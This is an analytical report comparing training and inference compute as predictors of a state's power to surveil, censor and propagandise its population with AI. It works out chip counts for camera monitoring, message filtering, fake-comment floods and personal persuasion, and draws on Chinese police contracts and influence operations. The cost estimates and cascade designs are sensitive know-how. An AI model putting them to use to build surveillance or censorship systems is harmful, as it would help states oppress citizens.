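# Training compute and inference compute as predictors of a state's power to control its population with AI

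## What are training and inference compute, and why might the difference matter for political control?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Making such a network takes computing power, or "compute", and so does using it. In training, a developer feeds the network data such as text or images and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good. In inference, someone runs the finished model on new inputs, such as a question to a chatbot, a face from a street camera, or a post that may touch on a banned subject. A developer trains a model once, apart from later updates, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses it.

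*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists surveillance effective enough to oppress populations and large-scale influence operations among the extreme risks of AI. It also explains why governments are more interested in chips than in the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but a chip working for one user can't work for another at the same time. A state that wants to control people with AI therefore needs access to chips. It is less clear whether its power depends more on the compute used to train its models or on the compute available to run them.

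### The arithmetic of training and use

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Language models process and produce text as tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To process one token, a chip multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. This is called the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and which way to change it. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) gives the derivation, which goes back to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020.

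training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

Here N is the number of active parameters, D the number of tokens the model processes in training, and T the number it processes in use. N counts only active parameters because some models use only part of their weights for any one token. In a "dense" model every parameter is active, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes of the models whose compute it estimates. T includes both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, and *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each. The formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which becomes substantial in very long documents.

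Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run it. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Running the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or roughly 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Training therefore took as much compute as running the model on 47 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on. That ratio is the same for any model, since 6 divided by 2 is 3. A model that a ministry consults now and then will never process that many tokens, but one that reads a country's messages every day will eventually pass that point and continue to use more compute.

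The boundary between training and inference is less clear than the formulas suggest. Developers now follow the main training run with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many trial answers and the developer strengthens whatever produced the good ones. Writing trial answers is mechanically the same as inference, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reasonably counts this as training compute, since the two terms describe what the computing is for.

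### One site for months, or many sites at once

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on a single set of parameters. Each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the network, and the chips have to pool their corrections before the next step can begin. Slow links between them would leave expensive hardware waiting, which is why, as Sastry and colleagues explain, developers usually put the whole cluster in one place. (They add that training across many sites might become more practical, which would make it harder to detect.)

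Leading models also train for more than 100 days, on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Clusters have since grown much larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes single systems of more than 100,000 chips, whose hardware costs billions of dollars and which use as much power as a medium-sized city.

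Chips used for a large training run are unavailable for other work. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. By his estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time and would have had to tie up about half of them for three months while users and researchers waited. He thought that "would be pretty irresponsible". A government with a fixed number of chips faces the same choice between training a new model and running existing ones for its censors.

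Unlike training, inference does not need a single giant machine. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Copies don't need to exchange data, so a thousand of them can run in one hall or across a hundred provincial data centres. Small models can run on edge devices, which are cameras, phones or boxes with their own chips. Wide use also doesn't require a single owner, because once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people can run it on their own hardware.

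Memory speed often limits inference. A model handles a request in two phases. It first reads the whole input at once, which resembles training and keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again and uses them only briefly, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3, a Chinese model, moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation when writing as when reading. Handling many requests together helps, because one fetch of the weights then serves all of them. But each request also has its own store of intermediate results, and fetching those stays slow however many requests the operator combines, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for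 Large Language Models* (2026).

A censorship filter can use most of a chip's advertised computing speed because it processes a lot of text and outputs only a one-word verdict. The same chip will deliver much less of that speed when it runs a propaganda system that holds conversations, because the system has to generate text continually.

### Chips, speed and work done

People use "compute" for at least three different quantities. A count of chips is a stock. FLOP per second, or tokens per second, is a rate. Total FLOP is an amount of work, equal to the number of chips multiplied by the rate each achieves and the time it runs. GPT-4's training run used 25,000 chips for 95 days, or about 2 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that the run took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies that each chip delivered about 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical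 Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the petaflop-day, a unit of work whose name can be mistaken for a rate. One petaflop-day is the work done by running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day.

A model's training compute is the total computation used to train it. Training produces a file that a country can buy, download or steal. A country's capacity to run models is a rate, measured in computation per second, and it lasts only while the chips have power. One country's 10²⁶ FLOP training run therefore can't be compared directly with another's million chips.

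### How much compute there is

Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. This conversion is rough because it uses the peak speed in each chip's specifications and ignores memory speed. The data cover only dedicated AI accelerators from five large designers, which leaves out the small processors inside cameras and phones. For most of the underlying sales estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

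On this measure, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, about 16 million were running by then if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. The world stock tripled during 2025. The most recent growth figure is for new sales. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, or doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026). Stanford HAI gives a lower stock, 17.1 million, and faster growth, 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that period includes the buying rush of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold.

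Inference output can grow faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference, where a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anyone who estimates a state's inference capacity from H100-equivalents alone could miss a gain of that size.

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place since. The training compute of frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size and training time of several of their biggest models.

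A single training run uses a small share of the world's chips. Assuming an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, the GPT-4 figures imply that each H100 performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. At that rate, training Grok 4 over 100 days would occupy about 190,000 H100s, a little over 1 per cent of the 16 million that were probably running at the end of 2025. It is hard to say exactly what the rest were doing. According to reported figures used in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI spent about half its compute in 2025 on research and training and half on inference.

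### What control consists of, and who wants it

Most fears about AI and state power concern surveillance, censorship, propaganda and automated administration. Surveillance is the collection and interpretation of records of what people do and say and where they go, such as camera footage, calls and payments. Censorship restricts what people may publish or read by blocking or deleting material. Propaganda is meant to change what people believe or how they act, whether through mass-produced posts or a chatbot that argues with one person at a time. Automated administration uses models to do officials' work, such as ruling on permits and benefits, assigning risk scores, or deciding whom the police should visit. Each use requires a very large number of inference calls, which differ in length, difficulty and how serious an error would be.

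The compute needed for political control could also be quite different for a regime than for a faction. A regime already governs. It has police, courts and tax records, and it can order telephone companies to hand over data or requisition a data centre if it has to. Its problem is watching everyone, every day, for decades. A faction is a small group inside or near a state that seeks power the rest of the state has not granted it, such as army officers, a leader's inner circle or the executives of an AI company. It may need its AI for only a few weeks, but it has few people to do the work and has to hide what it is doing from colleagues who could cut off its access.

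### The claim and its rival

The claim to be tested is that control depends on inference because a government must keep analysing new camera footage and filtering new posts for as long as it wants to maintain control. Demand for inference rises with the number of people, how much they say and do, and the length of time covered, all of which set the T in the inference formula. Training can happen elsewhere. If good open-weight models are freely available, a government that has never trained a model can run the same one as everyone else, and the extent of its control will depend on how many tokens it can process per citizen per day. Sastry and colleagues provide some support for this, writing that a model's impact correlates with how widely people deploy it.

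The strongest opposing view is that training matters more, because it produces the best models and these determine how much control a state can have. On this view, a weak model can't do some things however much it is used, such as following coded speech between dissidents or running a ministry's work with hardly any staff. A lead in training would then give a state kinds of control that nobody else has, as well as control over access to the best models. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, and the most common way of releasing them, used for 45, was through an interface to servers that the developer or a partner operates and can shut off. Some inference calls also matter far more than others, and Sastry and colleagues lend the view some support by regarding the link between deployment compute and impact as less clear-cut than the link between training compute and capability.

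Suppose two countries have equal populations and equal capacity to run models, but one has the best model in the world and the other has an open-weight model that is a year older. If inference compute is the better predictor of control, their governments should be able to watch and censor to about the same degree. If training compute is the better predictor, the government with the better model should be well ahead. If both countries instead had the same model but one had ten times the chips, the gap in control should be large on the first view and modest on the second.

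Inference scaling makes this test somewhat less clear. It means using more compute per query to get better answers from a model, for instance by generating many candidate answers and choosing the best. Sastry and colleagues note that many tokens from a small model can sometimes match fewer tokens from a large one. Where that works, a state can make up for a weaker model by using more compute on each query, but the same chips will then cover fewer people.

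## How much inference does it take to watch a population and filter its speech?

The number of chips a government needs to watch everyone depends on how many cameras or messages there are, how often a model examines each one, and how much computation each examination takes. The three calculations below multiply these quantities. The first starts from a dollar estimate in a March 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI. The conversion to chips and the other two calculations are this report's own arithmetic, based on stated assumptions.

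An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. All three calculations assume that it achieves 40 per cent of this, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and that the work is spread evenly over 24 hours. Models can often run on less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast, so a careful operator might need only half as many chips as estimated here.

### A general model on every American camera

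Patel assumed that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds. In this scenario, each frame becomes 1,000 tokens, and the model costs $0.10 per million tokens.

- 100 million cameras ÷ 10 seconds = 10 million frames per second
- 10 million frames × 1,000 tokens = 10¹⁰ tokens per second
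- 10¹⁰ tokens × 31.5 million seconds = 3.15 × 10¹⁷ tokens per year
- 3.15 × 10¹⁷ tokens at $0.10 per million = $31.5 billion per year

Patel rounded this to about $30 billion. Estimating the number of chips requires a model size, and 10 billion active parameters is a reasonable guess for a cheap multimodal model. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the model would need 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would occupy 500,000 H100s. That is about 3 per cent of the AI computing capacity that was probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. Processing the camera feeds for a year would take 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twelve times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

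The dollar and chip figures are roughly consistent. $31.5 billion spread over 500,000 H100s running all year is about $7 per chip per hour. A government that could rent them for $2 to $3 an hour would pay $9 billion to $13 billion a year, so the rest of Patel's price could cover the seller's profit and idle hours.

The weakest assumption is the frame rate of one frame every ten seconds. Someone walking covers about 14 metres in that time and can cross a camera's whole view between two frames. One frame per second would take 5 million H100s, and five frames per second would take 25 million, more than chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. So a general model can process occasional frames from every camera in a large country, but it can't yet monitor them all continuously.

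Patel also assumed that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the bill to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. That rate looks cautious, if anything, next to Epoch AI's 2025 price comparison, which found that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. But those tests used text, not camera frames, and the steepest falls were the most recent, so they may not last.

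A tenfold annual fall in price also doesn't mean that the number of chips needed, 500,000 here, would fall tenfold each year. Prices drop when a smaller model catches up with an older and larger one, when software gets more out of each chip, or when sellers accept thinner margins, and the last of these saves no computing. The Epoch AI figures for agentic inference mentioned earlier imply that each unit of computing yielded only about 1.8 times as much after a year. Most of a tenfold annual gain would therefore have to come from smaller models.

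### The same cameras with a small vision model

Police who only want to find faces, number plates or crowds don't need a model that can also write essays. They can use a small network that does one visual task. A typical one takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP per frame. (The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter doesn't apply here, because an image network of this kind may have only tens of millions of parameters but applies each of them at many positions in the picture.)

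- 10 million frames per second × 10¹⁰ FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second
- 10¹⁷ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip = 250 H100s

Small networks often leave a large chip idle while it waits for data. If utilisation fell to 10 per cent, the work would take 1,000 H100s, which would still fit in one modest data centre.

The cameras and frame rate are the same as in Patel's example, but the small model needs 2,000 times fewer chips because it uses only 10¹⁰ FLOP per frame. The general model uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per frame because it runs 10 billion parameters over each of 1,000 tokens.

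The extra computing makes the system more flexible. The small network can only do what its developers trained it to do, such as match a face to one on the list. An officer could ask the general model whether anyone in view is handing out leaflets, even if its developers never thought of leaflets. Whether that's worth 2,000 times the computing depends on how often the police have a new question.

They can also combine the two by having the small network examine every frame and pass only some to the general model. If it passes one in a thousand, the general model needs 500 H100s instead of 500,000, and the whole system needs 750. This system would miss anything the small network failed to flag, but it would cost a tiny fraction of what Patel's version would.

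### A nation's messages

Suppose a country has 1.4 billion people, about the population of China, and each person sends 100 messages a day of 30 tokens each. A general model with 10 billion active parameters processes every message and outputs a one-word verdict, which adds little to the compute required.

- 1.4 billion people × 100 messages × 30 tokens = 4.2 × 10¹² tokens per day
- 4.2 × 10¹² tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds = 4.9 × 10⁷ tokens per second
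- 4.9 × 10⁷ tokens × 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP = 9.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second
- 9.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip = about 2,400 H100s

Reading everything that 1.4 billion people write for a year would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

| Task | Model | FLOP per second | H100s needed | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million cameras, one frame every 10 seconds | General, 10 billion active parameters | 2 × 10²⁰ | 500,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ |
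| The same cameras and frame rate | Small vision model | 10¹⁷ | 250 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 messages a day from each of 1.4 billion people | General, 10 billion active parameters | 9.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2,400 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

The message figure could be too low for two reasons. People write more in the evening than at four in the morning, so a censor who wants to block messages before they arrive needs perhaps three times the average capacity. The censor also has to give the model the rules, and putting 500 tokens of instructions before every message would raise the number of chips needed almost eighteenfold, to about 43,000 H100s. The censor can avoid most of this increase by processing the instructions once and reusing the result, by checking many messages together, or by training the rules into the model.

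The compute needed for video is harder to avoid. If each person also posted one minute of video a day and the censor sampled one frame per second at 1,000 tokens per frame, the video would need about 49,000 H100s, twenty times as many as the text.

A larger model also needs more chips. Reading every message with a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would take about 98,000 H100s. But if a text model with 100 million parameters read everything and passed the most doubtful 1 per cent to the larger model, the whole job would take about 1,000 H100s, and the model reading the hard cases would be much better than the one in the original calculation.

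These numbers count against the claim that a state's inference compute predicts its control. Text censorship needs so little compute that any government able to buy a few thousand chips can read everything its citizens write, and ten times as many chips would add little unless it used them for larger models or for video. Inference compute could still separate strong from weak surveillance states if they wanted to run a general model on every camera's footage, because the half a million chips required would be hard to get.

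### What the sums leave out

Cameras send compressed video, which must be decompressed before a model can analyze it. AI chips have separate circuits for decompression, and these can reach capacity before the arithmetic units do. The state also has to transmit and store the video. If each camera sends 2 megabits per second, 100 million cameras produce about 2.2 exabytes a day. Keeping a month of that would take around 3 million 20-terabyte hard drives, which would cost far more than the 250 chips in the small-model example. The Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that the drive maker Seagate advertised disks "tailor made" for AI video systems that Chinese police use.

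Matching a face against a large database can take more compute than analysing the frame it appears in. To recognise a face, a network first turns it into a vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. A computer then compares this vector with those on file. Comparing it with a local watchlist of 50,000 people takes about 5 × 10⁷ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used to analyse the frame. Comparing it with all 1.4 billion people in a national register takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP, over a hundred times as much as analysing the frame. If every frame contained one face, the system would need about 36,000 H100s instead of 250. An index that skips unlikely matches can greatly reduce this number, but the compute saved is still one reason police might prefer short lists.

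Repeated searches multiply the work again. Suppose the police learn at the end of the month what they should have been looking for since the start. They would need thirty times the original 500,000 chips to search a month of Patel's stored frames within a day. If they had saved vectors or short written descriptions when the frames first arrived, they could search those with little compute, but they would find only what the first model had recorded.

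Much surveillance needs almost no AI computing. Kang describes systems that combine records of calls, payments, flights, hotel bookings and even water use. In Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, administrators often graded people on a 100-point scale, with deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. An ordinary laptop could calculate these scores for all 23 million residents. The hard part was getting banks, railways and phone companies to hand over their data, which took political power.

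### The chips in Chinese police systems

The Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang is the best-known large computer used to watch a population. *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology* (Low, 2020) reprints a New York Times report on it by Paul Mozur and Don Clark. The centre opened in 2016 with Intel and Nvidia chips, and two data centres run by Chinese security forces stand next door. In 2017 local officials said it would support Sharp Eyes, a police video project, and could search 100 million photos in a second. By 2018, according to company disclosures, it could connect to 10,000 video feeds but analyse only 1,000 of them at once.

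So nine feeds in ten went unanalysed at any moment, even where the state was making an extreme effort. The centre's computer was then among the 500 fastest in the world, and new chips, including Nvidia's V100, helped it rise from 221st to 135th place by November 2019. It's unclear what limited the number of feeds it could analyse. Sugon, the Chinese company behind the centre, later said that the systems had proved ineffective and that the centre had switched them to other uses. Sugon had an obvious motive for saying so, since the United States had restricted sales to Chinese companies implicated in abuses. Chinese state media also still described the centre as a processor of video and images in September 2020.

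Police contracts give a better idea of how much hardware a camera needs. The Register, a technology news site, describes a December 2022 contract obtained by the surveillance trade publication IPVM. It covers 210 cameras, drones, routers and camera poles from Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker, along with software that analyses faces and bodies and sorts people into "Uyghur", "non-minority" and "unknown". It also requires a server with at least eight Nvidia T4s, small chips for running trained models. Candid.Technology reports that Nvidia denied any part in the project.

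Eight T4s have about half the peak speed of one H100. If all 210 items were cameras, the system had about 0.0025 of an H100 per camera. At that ratio, 100 million cameras would need 250,000 H100-equivalents, a thousand times the 250 in the small-model calculation.

The frame rate probably accounts for most of that gap. Ordinary video runs at about 25 frames per second, which is 250 times as many frames as one every ten seconds. The remaining factor of four could come from running separate networks for faces and bodies, or from spare capacity for busy hours. So the contract roughly supports the assumption about computing per frame, but suggests that police want far more frames than Patel assumed. One contract is weak evidence, though. And if some of the 210 items were poles and routers, there was even more hardware per camera.

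By the same ratio, analysing 1,000 feeds at once takes two or three H100s, so the limit at Urumqi looks strangely low for one of the world's fastest computers. Either the video system had only a small part of the machine, or decoding, networks and software limited it long before arithmetic capacity did.

Other contracts name similar hardware. IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* found at least eight Chinese police projects that required Intel and Nvidia chips for software that detects Uyghurs. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* describes a document in which Huawei and the face-recognition company Megvii say their system ran on Nvidia's Tesla P4, an older inference card. According to Low, police in the Xinjiang counties of Yanqi and Qitai bought surveillance systems in 2019 that ran on lower-level Intel chips. Kang reports that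 Nvidia and Intel chips were still critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025.

None of this is frontier training hardware, apart from the V100s at Urumqi. The police expect to use it for a long time. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports that Hikvision had contracts to build and operate police projects for 11 to 21 years.

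*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) looked for newer evidence among about 420,000 projects that Xinjiang authorities had approved, selecting those that mentioned data centres. In one, a vocational school in Yanqi signed a contract worth about $113,000 in October 2024 for a "smart campus". Ten desktop computers with Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti gaming cards handle face recognition. The system follows students through dormitories and the cafeteria and sends an alert with a photograph when someone breaks curfew. Together, the ten cards have at most about the peak speed of one H100.

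C4ADS (2026), the American research group that published Kondi's report, notes that the chips in the school's contract fall below the threshold of US export controls. Those controls target chips powerful enough for advanced AI, so they do little to stop a school or a county police force from running a face-recognition network. However, Kondi warns against generalizing from individual cases. Judging by the sums above, a much larger system with a general model on each camera would probably need chips that the controls cover.

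Most of the restricted chips that C4ADS traced elsewhere were officially for other purposes. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counts at least 56 such chips that universities and research institutes bought for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The stated uses include a communications management platform and the remote control of a container terminal, but also a face-recognition server for "smart classrooms" at a university for ethnic minorities. These purchases are weak evidence about the police, because C4ADS was describing universities as a channel for obtaining chips, and stated purposes can be false.

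Much larger purchases may follow. The Decoder reports that Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If Chinese authorities obtained all of these chips and used them only for cameras, they could run Patel's general model on about 23 million cameras. Alternatively, they could run a small vision model at more than six frames per second on each of 700 million cameras, which is about the highest estimate of the number in China. But these are only plans, sales of such chips to China were restricted, and there is no evidence that all of them are meant for surveillance. Kondi considers the region's remote data centres well suited to training, because delays in sending data across the country matter less for training than for live services.

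### Policing and censorship in practice

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes the "City Brain" of Pudong, a district of Shanghai, which was connected to at least 290,000 cameras in 2021. Watching them all would take about 1,450 H100s with Patel's general model and frame rate, or about 725 H100-equivalents at the Hikvision contract's ratio of hardware to cameras. Either approach is therefore feasible even for a very heavily watched district.

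Pudong's townships and neighbourhoods have their own platforms beneath the district's. A 2023 procurement document for Zhangjiang lists 2,300 video sources and specifies algorithms that find illegally parked vehicles and raise an alarm when a crowd gathers. The town can pass its alarms up to the City Brain. This roughly matches the combination described earlier, in which models that use little compute process everything and more compute-intensive analysis deals with what they flag.

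Chinese police have begun to use language models. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, to help process data. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of Chinese military procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, but less adoption by the police.

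R1 works only with text, so it reads what other software has already extracted from the video. This reading takes very little computing. Suppose a district produces 100,000 alerts a day and R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, reads 2,000 tokens about each. The arithmetic would use less than half the capacity of one H100. The district would still need at least nine H100s to hold all of R1's 671 billion parameters in memory, and most of their computing capacity would go unused. Finding enough officers to act on 100,000 alerts a day would be much harder than supplying the computing.

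Ryan and colleagues caution that both officials and vendors have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, and judge that the city brains are still at a fairly early stage of using generative AI. That fits with the hardware in the contracts, which is enough to recognise faces but far too little to monitor everything with a general model.

Censorship in China has a similar division of labour, according to Ryan and colleagues. AI now does much of the censoring, deleting banned material within seconds. Keyword lists catch the easy cases. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, sells a platform whose models check text, images, audio and live video and estimate how likely each item is to break the rules. Depending on that probability, the platform blocks the item, slows its spread or queues it for a person to review. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the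 models.

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for censoring their own users, so the companies pay for the computing and the state doesn't have to own the chips. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, censors its own platforms and sells the same service to smaller firms. Baidu offers a censorship service too, including a version that customers install on their own servers. A count of government-owned chips would therefore leave out most of the country's censorship capacity.

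Companies still hire people to make the difficult judgments. In more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, Ryan and colleagues found employers asking for political acumen and a sense of which news is about to become sensitive. Reviewers deal with satire, coded speech and sudden changes in the party line, as well as posts in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which commercial models handle badly. Companies have machines check a vast volume of material and then pay people to correct the mistakes. If China were short of inference compute, we might expect companies to ration it and leave some posts unchecked. This suggests that model quality limits censorship more than inference compute does, although Ryan and colleagues expect better models to reduce the need for reviewers.

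### Cameras with their own chips

Much of the work can happen outside a data centre. The Yanqi school's system includes 15 Hikvision face-recognition terminals, ten at building entrances and five in the cafeteria. Each one stores 50,000 faces and identifies a person in under 0.2 seconds, Kondi reports. A device like this can find the face, turn it into a vector and compare it with its own list, so it only has to send on a name, a time and a photograph.

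This removes most of the network traffic. A vector of 512 numbers takes up about one kilobyte, while the camera's video would take up 250 kilobytes every second. A cheap chip can also handle the computing. A camera processor with a peak speed of 10¹² operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that peak, can apply the small vision model to 40 frames per second, which is faster than ordinary video. A hundred million such cameras would have a combined peak speed equal to about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, but statistics on AI data centres would not include them.

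General models are much harder to run on edge devices. Patel's model would need about 50 seconds per frame on the same processor, and its weights would take up around 10 gigabytes of memory, a lot to put into every camera. For now, edge devices are good at looking for people already on a list. A 50,000-face database covers a school or a small town but not a nation, and someone has to send each device a new list whenever the police add a name. To ask new questions about old footage, the police still need to store the video and run a larger model on it elsewhere.

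## How much inference do propaganda and automated administration take?

Unlike surveillance and censorship, propaganda and administration require a model to write a lot, and chips generate text more slowly than they read it. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, and that its GPT-5 model generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. That comes to roughly 40 million tokens per H100-equivalent per day.

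The camera and message calculations assumed a rate about forty times higher. Most of the difference comes from model size and idle chips. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, rather than the 10 billion assumed in those calculations, and that chips running such models achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed. The rate of 40 million is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's calculation from OpenAI's chips alone gives a range of 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The chip counts below all use 40 million, so they apply to a state that runs a large model. A state running a model with 10 billion active parameters would need perhaps a tenth as many chips.

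### Flooding a country with posts

Suppose a government wants to publish 5 million fake comments a day in a country of 50 million people. For each comment, a language model reads 500 tokens describing the fake author, the message to promote and the post to answer, then writes 50 tokens.

- 5 million comments × 550 tokens = 2.75 × 10⁹ tokens per day
- 2.75 × 10⁹ ÷ 40 million tokens per H100-equivalent = about 70 H100-equivalents

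Known operations are much smaller than this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. The user said that 300 operators worked on these operations in one province and that other provinces had similar teams. The operations used thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The user also claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a small network that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this.

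The user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. One H100 could write 50,000 posts in less than a day, so a lack of computing power can't have held the unit back. It had trouble keeping accounts open and getting people to read its posts. In a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, the user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the unit's accounts within days. ChatGPT had refused to help plan that campaign, but the operators apparently went ahead without it.

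Having an existing audience greatly affects how many people see AI-written propaganda. Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, used ChatGPT to write posts. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and it attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

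OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese campaigns, one probably run by a private company with provincial governments as clients. Both used ChatGPT to write short comments and make images, and neither attracted much genuine engagement. OpenAI also investigated an elaborate Russian campaign built around a website of copied academic work, but the campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

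This evidence is skewed, because OpenAI can study only the operations it detects, and most of the measured posts were on foreign platforms. At home, a government can order platforms to promote its posts and delete the replies. Poor results on X are therefore weak evidence of how well the same comments would work on a network the government controls.

The Chinese company GoLaxy had more ambitious plans, according to 399 leaked pages in Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive at Vanderbilt University. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. According to Lawfare, its "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas. SC Media reports that the company uses DeepSeek. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's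 AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes how GoLaxy set out to track Taiwanese politicians and public sentiment during elections. Companies can exaggerate what their products do in internal documents, and none of this shows that the messages changed anyone's mind.

### A conversation with every citizen

Personal persuasion takes many more tokens, because the model has to answer each person's objections. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes, and the AI's replies averaged 294 words, or about 390 tokens.

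Suppose a government holds one such conversation with each of its 50 million citizens every day. The model's six replies come to about 2,350 tokens. The instructions, a short profile of the citizen and the citizen's messages might add another 2,650.

- 50 million conversations × 5,000 tokens = 2.5 × 10¹¹ tokens per day
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 40 million tokens per H100-equivalent = about 6,300 H100-equivalents

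This is about ninety times what the 5 million comments required. The estimate also assumes that the operator saves the model's intermediate results between replies. Otherwise the model must reread the whole exchange before each reply, which raises the total to about 23,000 tokens per conversation and 29,000 H100-equivalents. Even that is less than 0.2 per cent of the AI computing capacity that was probably running worldwide at the end of 2025.

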